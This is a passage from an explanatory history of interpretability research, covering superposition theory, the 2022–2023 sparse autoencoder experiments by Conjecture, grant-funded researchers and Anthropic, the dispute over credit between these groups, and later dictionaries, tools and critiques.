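Chris Mathwin and two collaborators worked on a way to undo this kind of mixing, in a project that began at MATS in summer 2023. Zhang and colleagues say one aim of Mathwin's LTFF grant was to find a suitable unit of analysis for interpretability, since a single attention head may not be one.

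The team trained a four-head layer to complete five patterns that all began with the same token. Four of the patterns each depended on one head, and the fifth depended on all four. They then trained a replacement layer of eight heads to reproduce the original's outputs, with a penalty for using several heads on the same pair of positions. In the replacement, each pattern depended on a single head, and removing the other heads didn't affect it. The method also worked on the team's other toy models, but they didn't try it on a language model. The method can't separate computation that is mixed between layers, or between heads that attend to different tokens, as in Greenspan and Wynroe's network.

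He, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used a similar approach on trained transformers. They replaced an attention layer with thousands of very simple heads, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic's team had also made attention superposition a priority, partly because of a toy model. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues shared results they described as preliminary. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit* (2026) points out that a head that looks uninterpretable in a language model might be doing several jobs or part of a larger job, and that researchers still can't easily tell which because they don't know the true features.

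### Computing with overlapping features

Anthropic's main toy model stores features and reads them back, but a useful network also has to compute with them. Elhage and colleagues had shown that a small network could calculate absolute values in superposition. Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni looked for a general theory of such computation. They first shared their work on the forums as *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a lightly edited version of about four months of private notes, then expanded its first section into a workshop paper with Lawrence Chan.

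Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and Chan are also borderline cases. Their 2024 paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, lists Cadenza Labs and Caltech as Hänni's affiliations, Apollo Research as Mendel's, and none for Vaintrob or Chan. A missing affiliation doesn't establish that a researcher was independent. Chan had a day job at ARC Evals, an organization that tests AI models, and was a part-time guest manager at the LTFF.

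Their basic task starts with *m* features that are each on or off, with only a few on at once. The network has to compute whether both features in each pair are on (their logical AND). One neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). With 1,000 features, the obvious design of one neuron per pair needs 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead connected each neuron to a random subset of the features and gave it a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two features in its subset are on. They read off the AND of two features by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are on, every neuron in that group outputs at least 1. If only one is on, a neuron in the group responds only if its subset contains another active feature. That is rare when few features are on, so the average stays near zero.

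The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log *m* if each input feature has its own dimension, but roughly as √*m*, with additional logarithmic factors, if the inputs are already in superposition. Deep networks need more because small errors in one layer can grow in the next. Hänni and colleagues alternated computing layers with error-correcting ones to control these errors. They proved that a network with about *m*^(2/3) neurons per layer can run sparse circuits with *m* features per layer, for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 neurons per layer would be enough for a million features per layer.

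The logarithms matter at realistic sizes. The proof for the simplest case uses a number of neurons proportional to (log *m*)⁸. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, that is about 5 million neurons for 1,000 features, ten times as many as the obvious design. The proof may well use more neurons than necessary, but a result about growth rates can't show how much a real network gains from superposition.

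Theorists have since built on this work. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) called the original framework "groundbreaking" and proved the first lower bounds. For a broad class of problems, computing *m′* features takes at least on the order of √(*m′* log *m′*) neurons and *m′* log *m′* parameters. These bounds apply to networks that can be set up for any problem in the class, so a network designed for one fixed task, such as computing every pair at once, can use fewer neurons. The circuits of Hänni and colleagues use more than the minimum, which leaves room for better designs. Adler and Shavit presented the results at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2026. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) compares two geometries for such computation.

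It is less certain that ordinary training produces computation of this kind. A toy model from 2025 appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than computing 50 of them perfectly would give. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the advantage to a flaw in the set-up, which unintentionally mixed the inputs together in the training targets. The advantage grew with more mixing and disappeared without it. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training did not produce them in this case.

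### Superposition in trained language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) provided the most direct evidence of superposition in real language models. Wes Gurnee, who listed an MIT address, proposed the project and did most of the work. Nanda, who listed "Independent" as an affiliation, supervised most of the technical side. The collaboration began through MATS, and MIT supplied the computing power.

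The team used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations, and limited each probe to a small number of neurons. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe works with one neuron, the model may have a neuron dedicated to that feature. If it needs several, the feature may be in superposition.

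Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and found many single neurons that seemed to detect their term almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many different unrelated phrases. But when the team added the activations of three neurons that responded to "social security", the sum separated that phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. They believed this was the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model.

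Phrases suit superposition unusually well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given word, so no two are ever active at the same position. This is close to the toy model's best case, in which features are sparse and rarely occur together.

In the middle layers, the team found neurons that each seemed to detect a single feature, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. When they set the French neuron to zero in the smallest model, its loss on French text rose by 8 per cent, with little effect on other text. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, the rise was 0.2 per cent. These increases show that the models use these neurons. The evidence for superposition in the compound terms was less direct. Neurons in the first quarter of the layers tended to have large input weights and negative biases, as the toy models predict.

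Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged other explanations for their results. For example, a probe that needs three neurons may have found a combination of three separate features, such as being alive, being female and playing football. They studied only one family of models, so they were guessing when they expected the findings to carry over to GPT-4. They doubted that anyone could build a competitive language model without superposition. They thought attempts to remove it, such as Anthropic's earlier experiment with a different activation function, probably only hid it or would make models worse.

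Hänni and colleagues later proved that a linear probe can read the AND of any two inputs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. The experiment on the French neuron does show that the model uses that neuron, but the "social security" result doesn't show that the model uses the sum of the three neurons.

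The theory also predicts that networks that compute in superposition correct small errors. Stefan Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, where slightly changing the activations barely affected the output. Hänni and colleagues considered this only weak evidence for error correction. They also thought it was an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, as their constructions require.

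## The sparse autoencoder experiments of 2022 and 2023

The features of a language model, unlike those of a toy network, aren't known in advance. Between December 2022 and October 2023, three groups used sparse autoencoders to look for them in the activations of small language models. The first group worked at the company Conjecture, the second consisted mostly of people living on grants, and the third worked at Anthropic.

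### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with a single hidden layer. It takes a list of activations *x* from a language model, converts it into a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild *x* from that longer list. Cunningham and colleagues used this version:

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix *M* is a direction in the language model's activation space, and *Mx* measures how far *x* lies along each direction. The bias *b* is usually negative, so it acts as a threshold, and the ReLU sets everything below the threshold to zero. The result, *c*, has one coefficient for each direction in the dictionary. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds the results to produce the reconstruction, *x̂*.

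Training adjusts *M* and *b* to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients (the ReLU ensures none is negative) multiplied by a number α that the experimenter chooses. Every direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

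Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional space contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activation is (1, 1). The decoder can rebuild it with a coefficient of 1 on each of the first two directions, or with a coefficient of about 1.41 on the third. The penalty favours the second option because its coefficients add up to 1.41 rather than 2. This is correct if (1, 1) represents one feature, but if it represents two features that often occur together, the autoencoder has merged them.

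The penalty also makes coefficients slightly too small. If one feature is active with a true strength of 1, and α is 0.2, the loss for a coefficient *c* is (1 − *c*)² + 0.2*c*. This is lowest when *c* is 0.9.

The experimenter must also choose the size of the dictionary. In their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used twice as many directions as dimensions (1,024 for 512). In general, 512 numbers can't determine 1,024 unknown coefficients, but they may if nearly all the coefficients are zero. The method therefore relies on the same sparsity that makes superposition possible.

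### Mean maximum cosine similarity

With artificial data, an experimenter can compare the learned directions with the true ones. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For directions of length 1, it equals their dot product. To calculate the mean maximum cosine similarity, the experimenter finds each true feature's highest similarity to any learned direction, then averages these values.

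For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learned directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The first true feature has a similarity of 0.8 with the first learned direction and 0 with the second, so its best match is 0.8. The second true feature has similarities of 0.6 and 1, so its best match is 1. The score is the average of 0.8 and 1, which is 0.9.

The score has two weaknesses. Extra learned directions can never lower it, even if they are duplicates or meaningless. It is also an average, so very different results can produce the same score. A score of 0.65 could mean that the autoencoder found every feature approximately, or that it found half of them perfectly and the other half no better than chance.

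### Conjecture's interim report

Anthropic's 2022 paper on toy models suggested three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, use dictionary learning to find the features afterwards, or combine the two. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, tried the second and posted an interim report in December 2022.

The team first made artificial activations in a 256-dimensional space. They chose 512 random directions as the true features and built each data point by adding up a few of them at random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The team then trained autoencoders on the data with many different penalties and dictionary sizes.

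The autoencoders recovered the true directions almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. The result held when the penalty varied almost tenfold and when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than the number of true features.

The team then turned to the neurons of a six-layer language model they had trained themselves. Since they didn't know its true features, they looked for indirect signs of success. One was whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same directions, because dictionaries that had found the true features would agree, while incorrect ones could differ in many ways. Another was the appearance of dead entries, directions that never activate, which had appeared in the artificial data once the dictionary had more entries than there were features.

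Neither sign was clear, since dictionaries of different sizes often contained different features and even the largest had no dead entries. Sharkey and colleagues suggested very tentatively that the model might have more than 100,000 features in a 256-dimensional space. Sharkey later regretted giving a number, because many people read too much into it despite the caveats. He also came to suspect that the autoencoders hadn't been trained for long enough.

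The method therefore worked on artificial data, but the results on a language model were inconclusive. The researchers released the report early so that others could start work. In the comments, an Anthropic researcher said the company's team had recently been doing very similar things with autoencoders, on simpler artificial data and on small image classifiers.

In January and February 2023, the Conjecture researchers switched to artificial data with eight features for every dimension. They also shrank the language model until its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, had only 16 dimensions. The plots for the language model now looked much more like those for the artificial data. Sharkey (2023) shared these results on 30 April in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*.

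The layer they studied had 64 neurons. Sharkey's update gives a very tentative estimate of 512 to 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label. *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, lists their interpretations of 31 randomly chosen features. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to Greek letters. They marked six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded both to equations and to words about the brain.

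### Replication with open code

Outsiders could read about Conjecture's method but couldn't run its code, which was proprietary. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith wrote their own version and published it with *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* before the summer 2023 MATS programme. Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné, who had worked on the method at MATS, supplied some of the code for generating data. Cunningham and Smith noted that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also repeated the experiment.

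About two weeks later, Cunningham posted a replication of the language model experiment. The new model had six layers, a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per layer. It was twice as wide as Conjecture's second model but still very poor at predicting text.

The replication also corrected a mistake by Conjecture, which had divided the L1 penalty by the number of dictionary entries. Doubling the dictionary therefore halved the penalty on each coefficient. As a result, the best value of α seemed to rise with dictionary size, and anyone searching for good settings had to vary both at once. A diagram by Robert Huben showed that the best α and the dictionary size rose in a fixed ratio. Without the division, one value of α worked for a wide range of sizes. Sharkey later called the original choice "pretty silly" and remembered Smith as the one who noticed the problem.

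Cunningham also looked at the individual similarities behind the average score. Most entries in a 512-entry dictionary had a nearly identical counterpart in larger dictionaries. But most entries in a 2,048-entry dictionary had no counterpart in one of 4,096, with best similarities of about 0.25 to 0.4. Huben found by simulation that random directions would produce similar values. Even so, the 2,048-entry dictionary had more well-matched entries than the 512-entry one. The autoencoders were thus finding a stable set of directions that grew with dictionary size, along with a lot of noise, and the average had hidden this pattern.

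Agreement between dictionaries shows that the method is consistent, but not that the language model uses the directions it finds. Many of the directions seemed to have clear meanings, such as letters used as variables in equations. Cunningham warned that the team couldn't conclude much from this until they had compared the directions with individual neurons and with the results of other methods. The post included a request to readers for a few thousand dollars to pay for that comparison.

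### Scoring thousands of features

OpenAI had recently published a way to automate such comparisons, and the team adapted it. For each feature, they measured its activation on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. They showed GPT-4 five of the fragments that activated the feature most strongly and asked it to explain what the feature responded to. They then gave the explanation to GPT-3.5, which predicted the feature's activation on every token of ten new fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean the explanation didn't help predict the activations.

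Cunningham posted the first results in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* during the MATS summer programme. The team had moved on to Pythia-70M, a public language model with six layers. In its second layer of neurons, the learned features scored higher than individual neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods. The explanation that one feature responded to dollar signs scored 0.38. The feature also responded to pound and euro signs, so a broader explanation would probably have scored higher.

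In the residual stream, the autoencoder's features scored no higher on the same measure than the stream's individual dimensions. Cunningham reported this null result prominently, then looked for the cause. Some individual dimensions stayed active throughout a fragment, such as one full of numbers. GPT-3.5 could use an explanation like "numeric values" to distinguish that fragment from a random one, which was enough for a high correlation even if GPT-3.5 couldn't predict any of the variation within the fragment. When Cunningham scored the strongly activating fragments and the random ones separately, the autoencoder's features scored higher than the individual dimensions on both.

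### The September 2023 paper

The team's full paper appeared in September 2023, after about four months of work by three main researchers. Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on 5 million to 50 million activations, mainly from the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

They compared the methods in Pythia-70M by scoring 150 features from each. The alternatives to the sparse autoencoder were individual dimensions, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most, and ICA finds directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible. Neither can find more directions than there are dimensions. ICA was also slow to run, so they fitted it to only about 4 million activations.

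The autoencoder's features scored much higher in the early layers, this time even when strong and random fragments were combined. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the method may work less well in later layers, or that features there may be harder to explain from the input alone because their main role is to affect the output. The individual dimensions, which had done well in the earlier post, now did no better than random directions. Cunningham and colleagues set negative activations to zero in these baselines, which may account for some of the change.

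The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five features in layer 1, in the dictionary's arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring feature was described as responding to the number 5, but its explanation also included personal names and some nouns.

A second experiment tested whether the model used the features. The team used indirect object identification, a task in which the model should predict "Bob" after reading that Alice and Bob went to a shop and Alice gave a snack to someone. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence with a different name in Bob's place and saved the autoencoder's coefficients. They then ran the model on the original sentence, changed a few of the coefficients to the saved values partway through, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the other sentence.

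Editing the model with features from a sparse autoencoder took fewer and smaller changes than editing it with PCA to get equally close to the target. An autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty didn't have this advantage, so sparsity was important. But sparser dictionaries lost more information, which limited how closely the edited model could match its target. The paper's main result from this experiment came from one layer and one task, and PCA was the only established method used for comparison.

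The team also examined some features by hand. One responded almost entirely to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. They traced another, which predicted closing brackets, back through features in earlier layers. The team selected these examples, so they show that such features exist but not how common they are.

The autoencoders missed a lot. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. This is an increase of about 0.47 in cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. The method also had trouble with neurons outside the early layers. In some dictionaries with twice as many entries as neurons, fewer than half the entries were active enough to score.

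On the Alignment Forum, a reader pointed out that the paper had no related work section and mostly cited other AI safety groups. The reader also suggested half a dozen academic papers. Cunningham admitted to "a big hole in my knowledge" and promised to add more background. A later version has a related work section that cites several of the suggested papers. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference, where the author order changed and Huben is listed first.

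### Anthropic's one-layer model

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they focused on one with 4,096.

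They had first tried to train models without superposition, but found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic. For example, a model might have one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first input, the model predicts the token that follows it perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the inputs, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

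That left dictionary learning, for which Bricken and colleagues tried several established algorithms. They preferred the autoencoder, partly because it could handle very large datasets. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the language model couldn't access. An autoencoder was less likely to do this because it is about as powerful as a layer of the model.

Anthropic's design differed from that of Cunningham and colleagues in a few ways. The encoder and decoder had separate weights, so the direction that detected a feature could differ from the one that rebuilt it. The autoencoder also subtracted a learned bias from its input and added it back to the output. During training, the team periodically reset dead entries to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This addressed the dead entries that had left many of the other team's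 dictionaries partly unused, although 168 of the 4,096 entries in Anthropic's main dictionary still never activated.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. When the team removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matched the feature, and the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

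Bricken and colleagues chose that example because it was easy to check, so they also tested a broader sample. Adam Jermyn rated 412 sets of examples from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The examples included weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning when only their strongest activations are examined. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and examples rated above about 8 seemed quite interpretable. Jermyn was the only rater and had co-written the paper, but the features were also much easier than the neurons for the company's language model, Claude, to explain. Using those explanations, Claude judged which tokens a feature made more likely with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent for guessing.

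They also checked whether the features came from the model or from patterns in the text. When they shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder, it found many features for single tokens but few others that made sense. When they trained a second language model from a different random starting point, the typical feature had a counterpart in it with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron.

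The 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent of the neurons' contribution to the model's performance, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues advised caution about these figures, since the remaining few per cent might require a very large number of rare features. The figures also can't be compared directly with the rise in perplexity that Cunningham and colleagues reported. All the information from earlier layers passes through the residual stream, so a poor reconstruction there damages all later computation, whereas in Anthropic's test information could still bypass the neurons.

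Neel Nanda repeated the main experiment on a different one-layer model, and Anthropic published a summary of his results with the paper. Many of the features were interpretable, but more than half were very rarely active. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder direction, which Nanda couldn't interpret. He found that the encoder and decoder directions for a typical feature had a similarity of only 0.5, which was evidence against using one matrix for both, as Cunningham and colleagues had done.

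### The dispute over credit

In the LTFF's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Linchuan Zhang described the work on sparse autoencoders, by both independent researchers and Anthropic, as "some of the most meaningful advances" in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. Zhang admitted to not being an expert. A senior figure in technical AI safety, whom Zhang didn't name, had read an earlier draft and strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's work was much more valuable than the independent work because only Anthropic's gave other researchers enough evidence to justify extending it. Zhang found this argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing.

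The order of events matters here, as does who was paying the people involved:

| Date | Contribution | People and their positions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Suggestion of dictionary learning as one response to superposition | Anthropic's team |
| December 2022 | Recovery of known features with a sparse autoencoder; first trial on a language model | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at Conjecture |
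| January–February 2023 | First readable features, from a tiny language model | The same three, who had left Conjecture by the time of the replications |
| Before summer 2023 | Open code; correction of the penalty | Cunningham and Smith, with help from Huben |
| Summer 2023 | First automated scores against other methods | Cunningham, at MATS, with the later paper's other authors |
| September 2023 | Full paper on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Cunningham, helped by MATS; Smith, on LTFF money; Huben, on an Open Philanthropy grant; Ewart, at EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre; Sharkey, at Apollo Research |
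| October 2023 | Large-scale study of a one-layer model | 24 authors, all at Anthropic |

The method predates the grantees' work. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge introduced it to this line of research as employees of a company, following up a suggestion from Anthropic. Academics had already used dictionary learning on language models, including a team that applied it to a 12-layer transformer in 2021. The September paper also had a salaried senior researcher, since Sharkey supervised it while working at Apollo Research.

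Anthropic didn't take the idea from the grantees either. Its researchers were already experimenting with autoencoders when the Conjecture report came out, and Bricken had repeated the report's toy experiment by the time Cunningham and Smith published their replication. Anthropic did publish later, as Zhang said, but only by a few weeks, far too short a time for a project of that size to have started from the September paper. Huben reached a similar view in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. Both teams had followed the Conjecture report, though Huben didn't know how directly it had influenced Anthropic. Huben believed both were pleased to discover the overlap because each had in effect replicated the other's work.

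Bricken and colleagues described the September paper as a parallel investigation and cited the forum posts that led up to it. They wrote that Sharkey's team deserved credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had been exploring as one of several options. They mistakenly wrote that Conjecture's language model had one layer instead of six.

The senior figure was right that Anthropic had stronger evidence that the features were interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues relied mainly on automated scores, which were modest and showed little advantage in the last layer. They did not collect blind human ratings, test the method on a model with shuffled weights, or compare separately trained models. A sceptical reader in September 2023 could reasonably have doubted that the method found real features of the model, although the experiment on indirect objects gave some evidence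 that it did.

The claim that the independent work wasn't worth extending is harder to defend, because Bricken and colleagues, whose Anthropic study was supposedly superior, treated it as support for further work. They had studied only a one-layer model, in which features affect the output almost directly, and they acknowledged that their results might not carry over to deeper models. When they discussed applying the method to much larger models, they cited the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which studied models with several layers, alongside their own preliminary results as a reason for optimism.

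Bricken and colleagues also used Smith's report of features that responded to every occurrence of a single token. These features had seemed odd because a model can handle such simple patterns without its neurons. The team found the same kind of feature in small dictionaries. In larger ones, a feature for the letter P split into many features for P in different contexts, which suggested that Smith's features were coarse versions of more specific ones.

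Later work doesn't show which paper mattered more. When Anthropic applied the method to one of its commercial models in May 2024, Huben wrote in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the design was almost identical to the one both teams had used eight months earlier. Researchers still cite the two papers together, as in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), but a citation doesn't show which one persuaded anyone to use the method.

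Zhang's description is fair if it covers the whole body of work, but too generous if it covers only the grantees. The grantees turned an inconclusive company report into open code, corrected its loss function, and were the first of the three groups to publish systematic comparisons on a public language model. CoreWeave provided their computing power through EleutherAI, and OpenAI provided model credits. Anthropic then supplied most of the evidence that the features were real. By January 2025 Cunningham was also contributing to Anthropic's research, as a co-author of a note in *Circuits Updates* on training dictionaries more efficiently (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025).

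## Dictionaries, tools and tests after 2023

After companies adopted sparse autoencoders, researchers on stipends could not match the scale of their experiments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained their own in 2024, and DeepMind released a large set called Gemma Scope for its open Gemma 2 models. Individuals and small groups mostly did work that other researchers could reuse or that needed only a small public model. They trained and released dictionaries, maintained software, adjusted the training method, and looked for ways it failed.

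### Shared dictionaries and software

In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released 12 sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, one for the residual stream at each layer. The stream has 768 dimensions, and each dictionary has 32 times as many entries, or 24,576. According to the accompanying notes, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each autoencoder was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. That is six times the maximum Cunningham and colleagues had used, but less than 4 per cent of Anthropic's 8 billion. Bloom later reported that a bug had disrupted the technique for reviving dead entries, but that the dictionaries were still quite good.

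Until then, anyone who wanted to study features in a language model usually had to train an autoencoder first. Bloom's set covered every layer of a model that researchers already knew well, and Johnny Lin soon made it browsable on Neuronpedia, his website, which had started with individual neurons. Each of Bloom's features got a page showing the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Visitors can also search for features, or turn one up and see how the model's writing changes. The set's label, "res-jb", stands for "residuals by Joseph Bloom".

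Neuronpedia also lists dictionaries for GPT-2 Small from two larger organizations, Apollo Research and OpenAI, which released them in May and June 2024. In 2026 the site still hosted Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*.

SAELens, which began as one grantee's training code, is a software library for training sparse autoencoders and examining the results. Its package page, *SAE Lens*, credits many contributors and names Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers. The library gives researchers a common format for dictionaries. Its documentation, which Decode Research hosts, explains how to load DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries, any SAELens dictionary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and dictionaries made with other libraries, for which the user must write a converter.

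TransformerLens is older and more general. It lets a researcher run a language model and read or change the activations at any named point inside the model. Neel Nanda created it, and Bryce Meyer, an LTFF grantee, later took over maintenance. Much of the other software is written to work with it. For example, the files in Bloom's set use its names for the places where the activations came from.

Maintaining a library means fixing bugs and adding new models, which rarely leads to a paper. At the LTFF's typical rate, the money Manifund's regrantors gave TransformerLens in 2025 and 2026 would pay for less than three months of work. Their grants to SAELens and related projects would pay for about one month.

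By early 2025 Bloom, Lin and their collaborator Curt Tigges listed their affiliation as Decode Research, the small organization which runs Neuronpedia. Tools that had started on personal grants now had an organization behind them, and their makers were no longer strictly independent.

### BatchTopK

The L1 penalty in the 2023 autoencoders makes coefficients too small. OpenAI's researchers avoided this in 2024 with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest coefficients for each token and sets the rest to zero. But TopK uses the same number of features for every token, however much information the token's activations contain.

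Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied TopK's limit to a whole batch of tokens rather than to each token. Suppose *k* is 2 and a batch has two tokens. The first has possible coefficients of 5, 4 and 3, and the second has 2 and 0.5. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest coefficients in the batch, so it keeps the 3 instead of the 0.5 and still averages two features per token.

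Selecting coefficients across a whole batch would make the result for one token depend on the other tokens in the batch. After training, the autoencoder therefore uses a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest coefficients kept in earlier batches.

Bussmann and colleagues trained each autoencoder on a billion tokens. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK at the same average sparsity. BatchTopK used a single feature for some tokens and more than 80 for others. Results were closer against JumpReLU, a DeepMind design that learns a separate threshold for each feature. BatchTopK did better in every test on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations more accurately but disrupted the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting.

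BatchTopK is also convenient because the experimenter sets the average number of active features directly. With JumpReLU, the experimenter has to try several penalties to reach the desired number. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether people found BatchTopK's features easier to understand. They assumed the features would be about as interpretable as TopK's because the two designs are so similar.

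### Composed features

A dictionary can reconstruct activations more accurately and still have the wrong features. The L1 penalty can favour one feature for a combination over two features for its parts, as in the earlier example of the activation (1, 1). In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) checked whether this happens in practice.

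They imagined data made of coloured shapes, in which every input has one colour and one shape. In the simplest version, with two colours and two shapes, a toy network like Anthropic's compressed the four features into two dimensions. It stored the two colours as opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes the same way along the other. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed data.

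The autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals, each of which represents a combination such as "green circle". When the colour and shape in an input were always equally strong, only one of five autoencoders found any true features. When the strengths varied independently, which should have made the parts easier to separate, the autoencoders learned the combinations even more cleanly. Some settings produced true features, but other runs with the same settings learned combinations and reached a lower loss, so choosing the autoencoder with the lowest loss would have meant choosing a wrong one.

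Anders and colleagues also tried showing the network a colour or shape alone in 75 per cent of inputs. This helped, but not reliably. Another proposed remedy, a penalty on directions that resemble each other, left the result unchanged or collapsed some of the directions into one.

The example is extreme because colours and shapes never occur apart, and Anders and colleagues acknowledged that the combinations could therefore be considered the natural features. It also has only two colours and two shapes, which make four combinations, the same as the number of features. Ten of each would make 100 combinations but only 20 features, and Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to find the true features when each combination was rare enough. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can learn combinations instead of the separate features, but not how often this happens in a language model.

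### No canonical units

Anthropic's 2023 study had raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by checking whether dictionaries are complete and whether their features can be divided further. Lee Sharkey, who had led the first experiments with the method at Conjecture, was a co-author.

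The researchers tested whether smaller dictionaries were complete by adding features from larger ones, a method they called stitching. If adding a feature reduces the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, the feature carries information that was missing. If the error rises, the dictionary probably represents the same information twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used similarity as a guide. For GPT-2 Small, they classed a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

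The team had eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated this feature, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger dictionary's. The team found new features at each increase in dictionary size they tested, from 768 to 12,288 features.

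To test whether features could be divided, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. The parts resembled features in small dictionaries trained on the model itself, which suggests that many features in larger dictionaries combine features that smaller ones represent separately.

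Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent. But it had also written the descriptions. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so a feature may contain much that its parts leave out.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size is right and advised researchers to try several for each task. They were unsure whether a unique and complete list of basic features exists. Their evidence came from two small models, but it weakened the assumption that more resources would eventually produce the correct dictionary.

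### Matryoshka autoencoders

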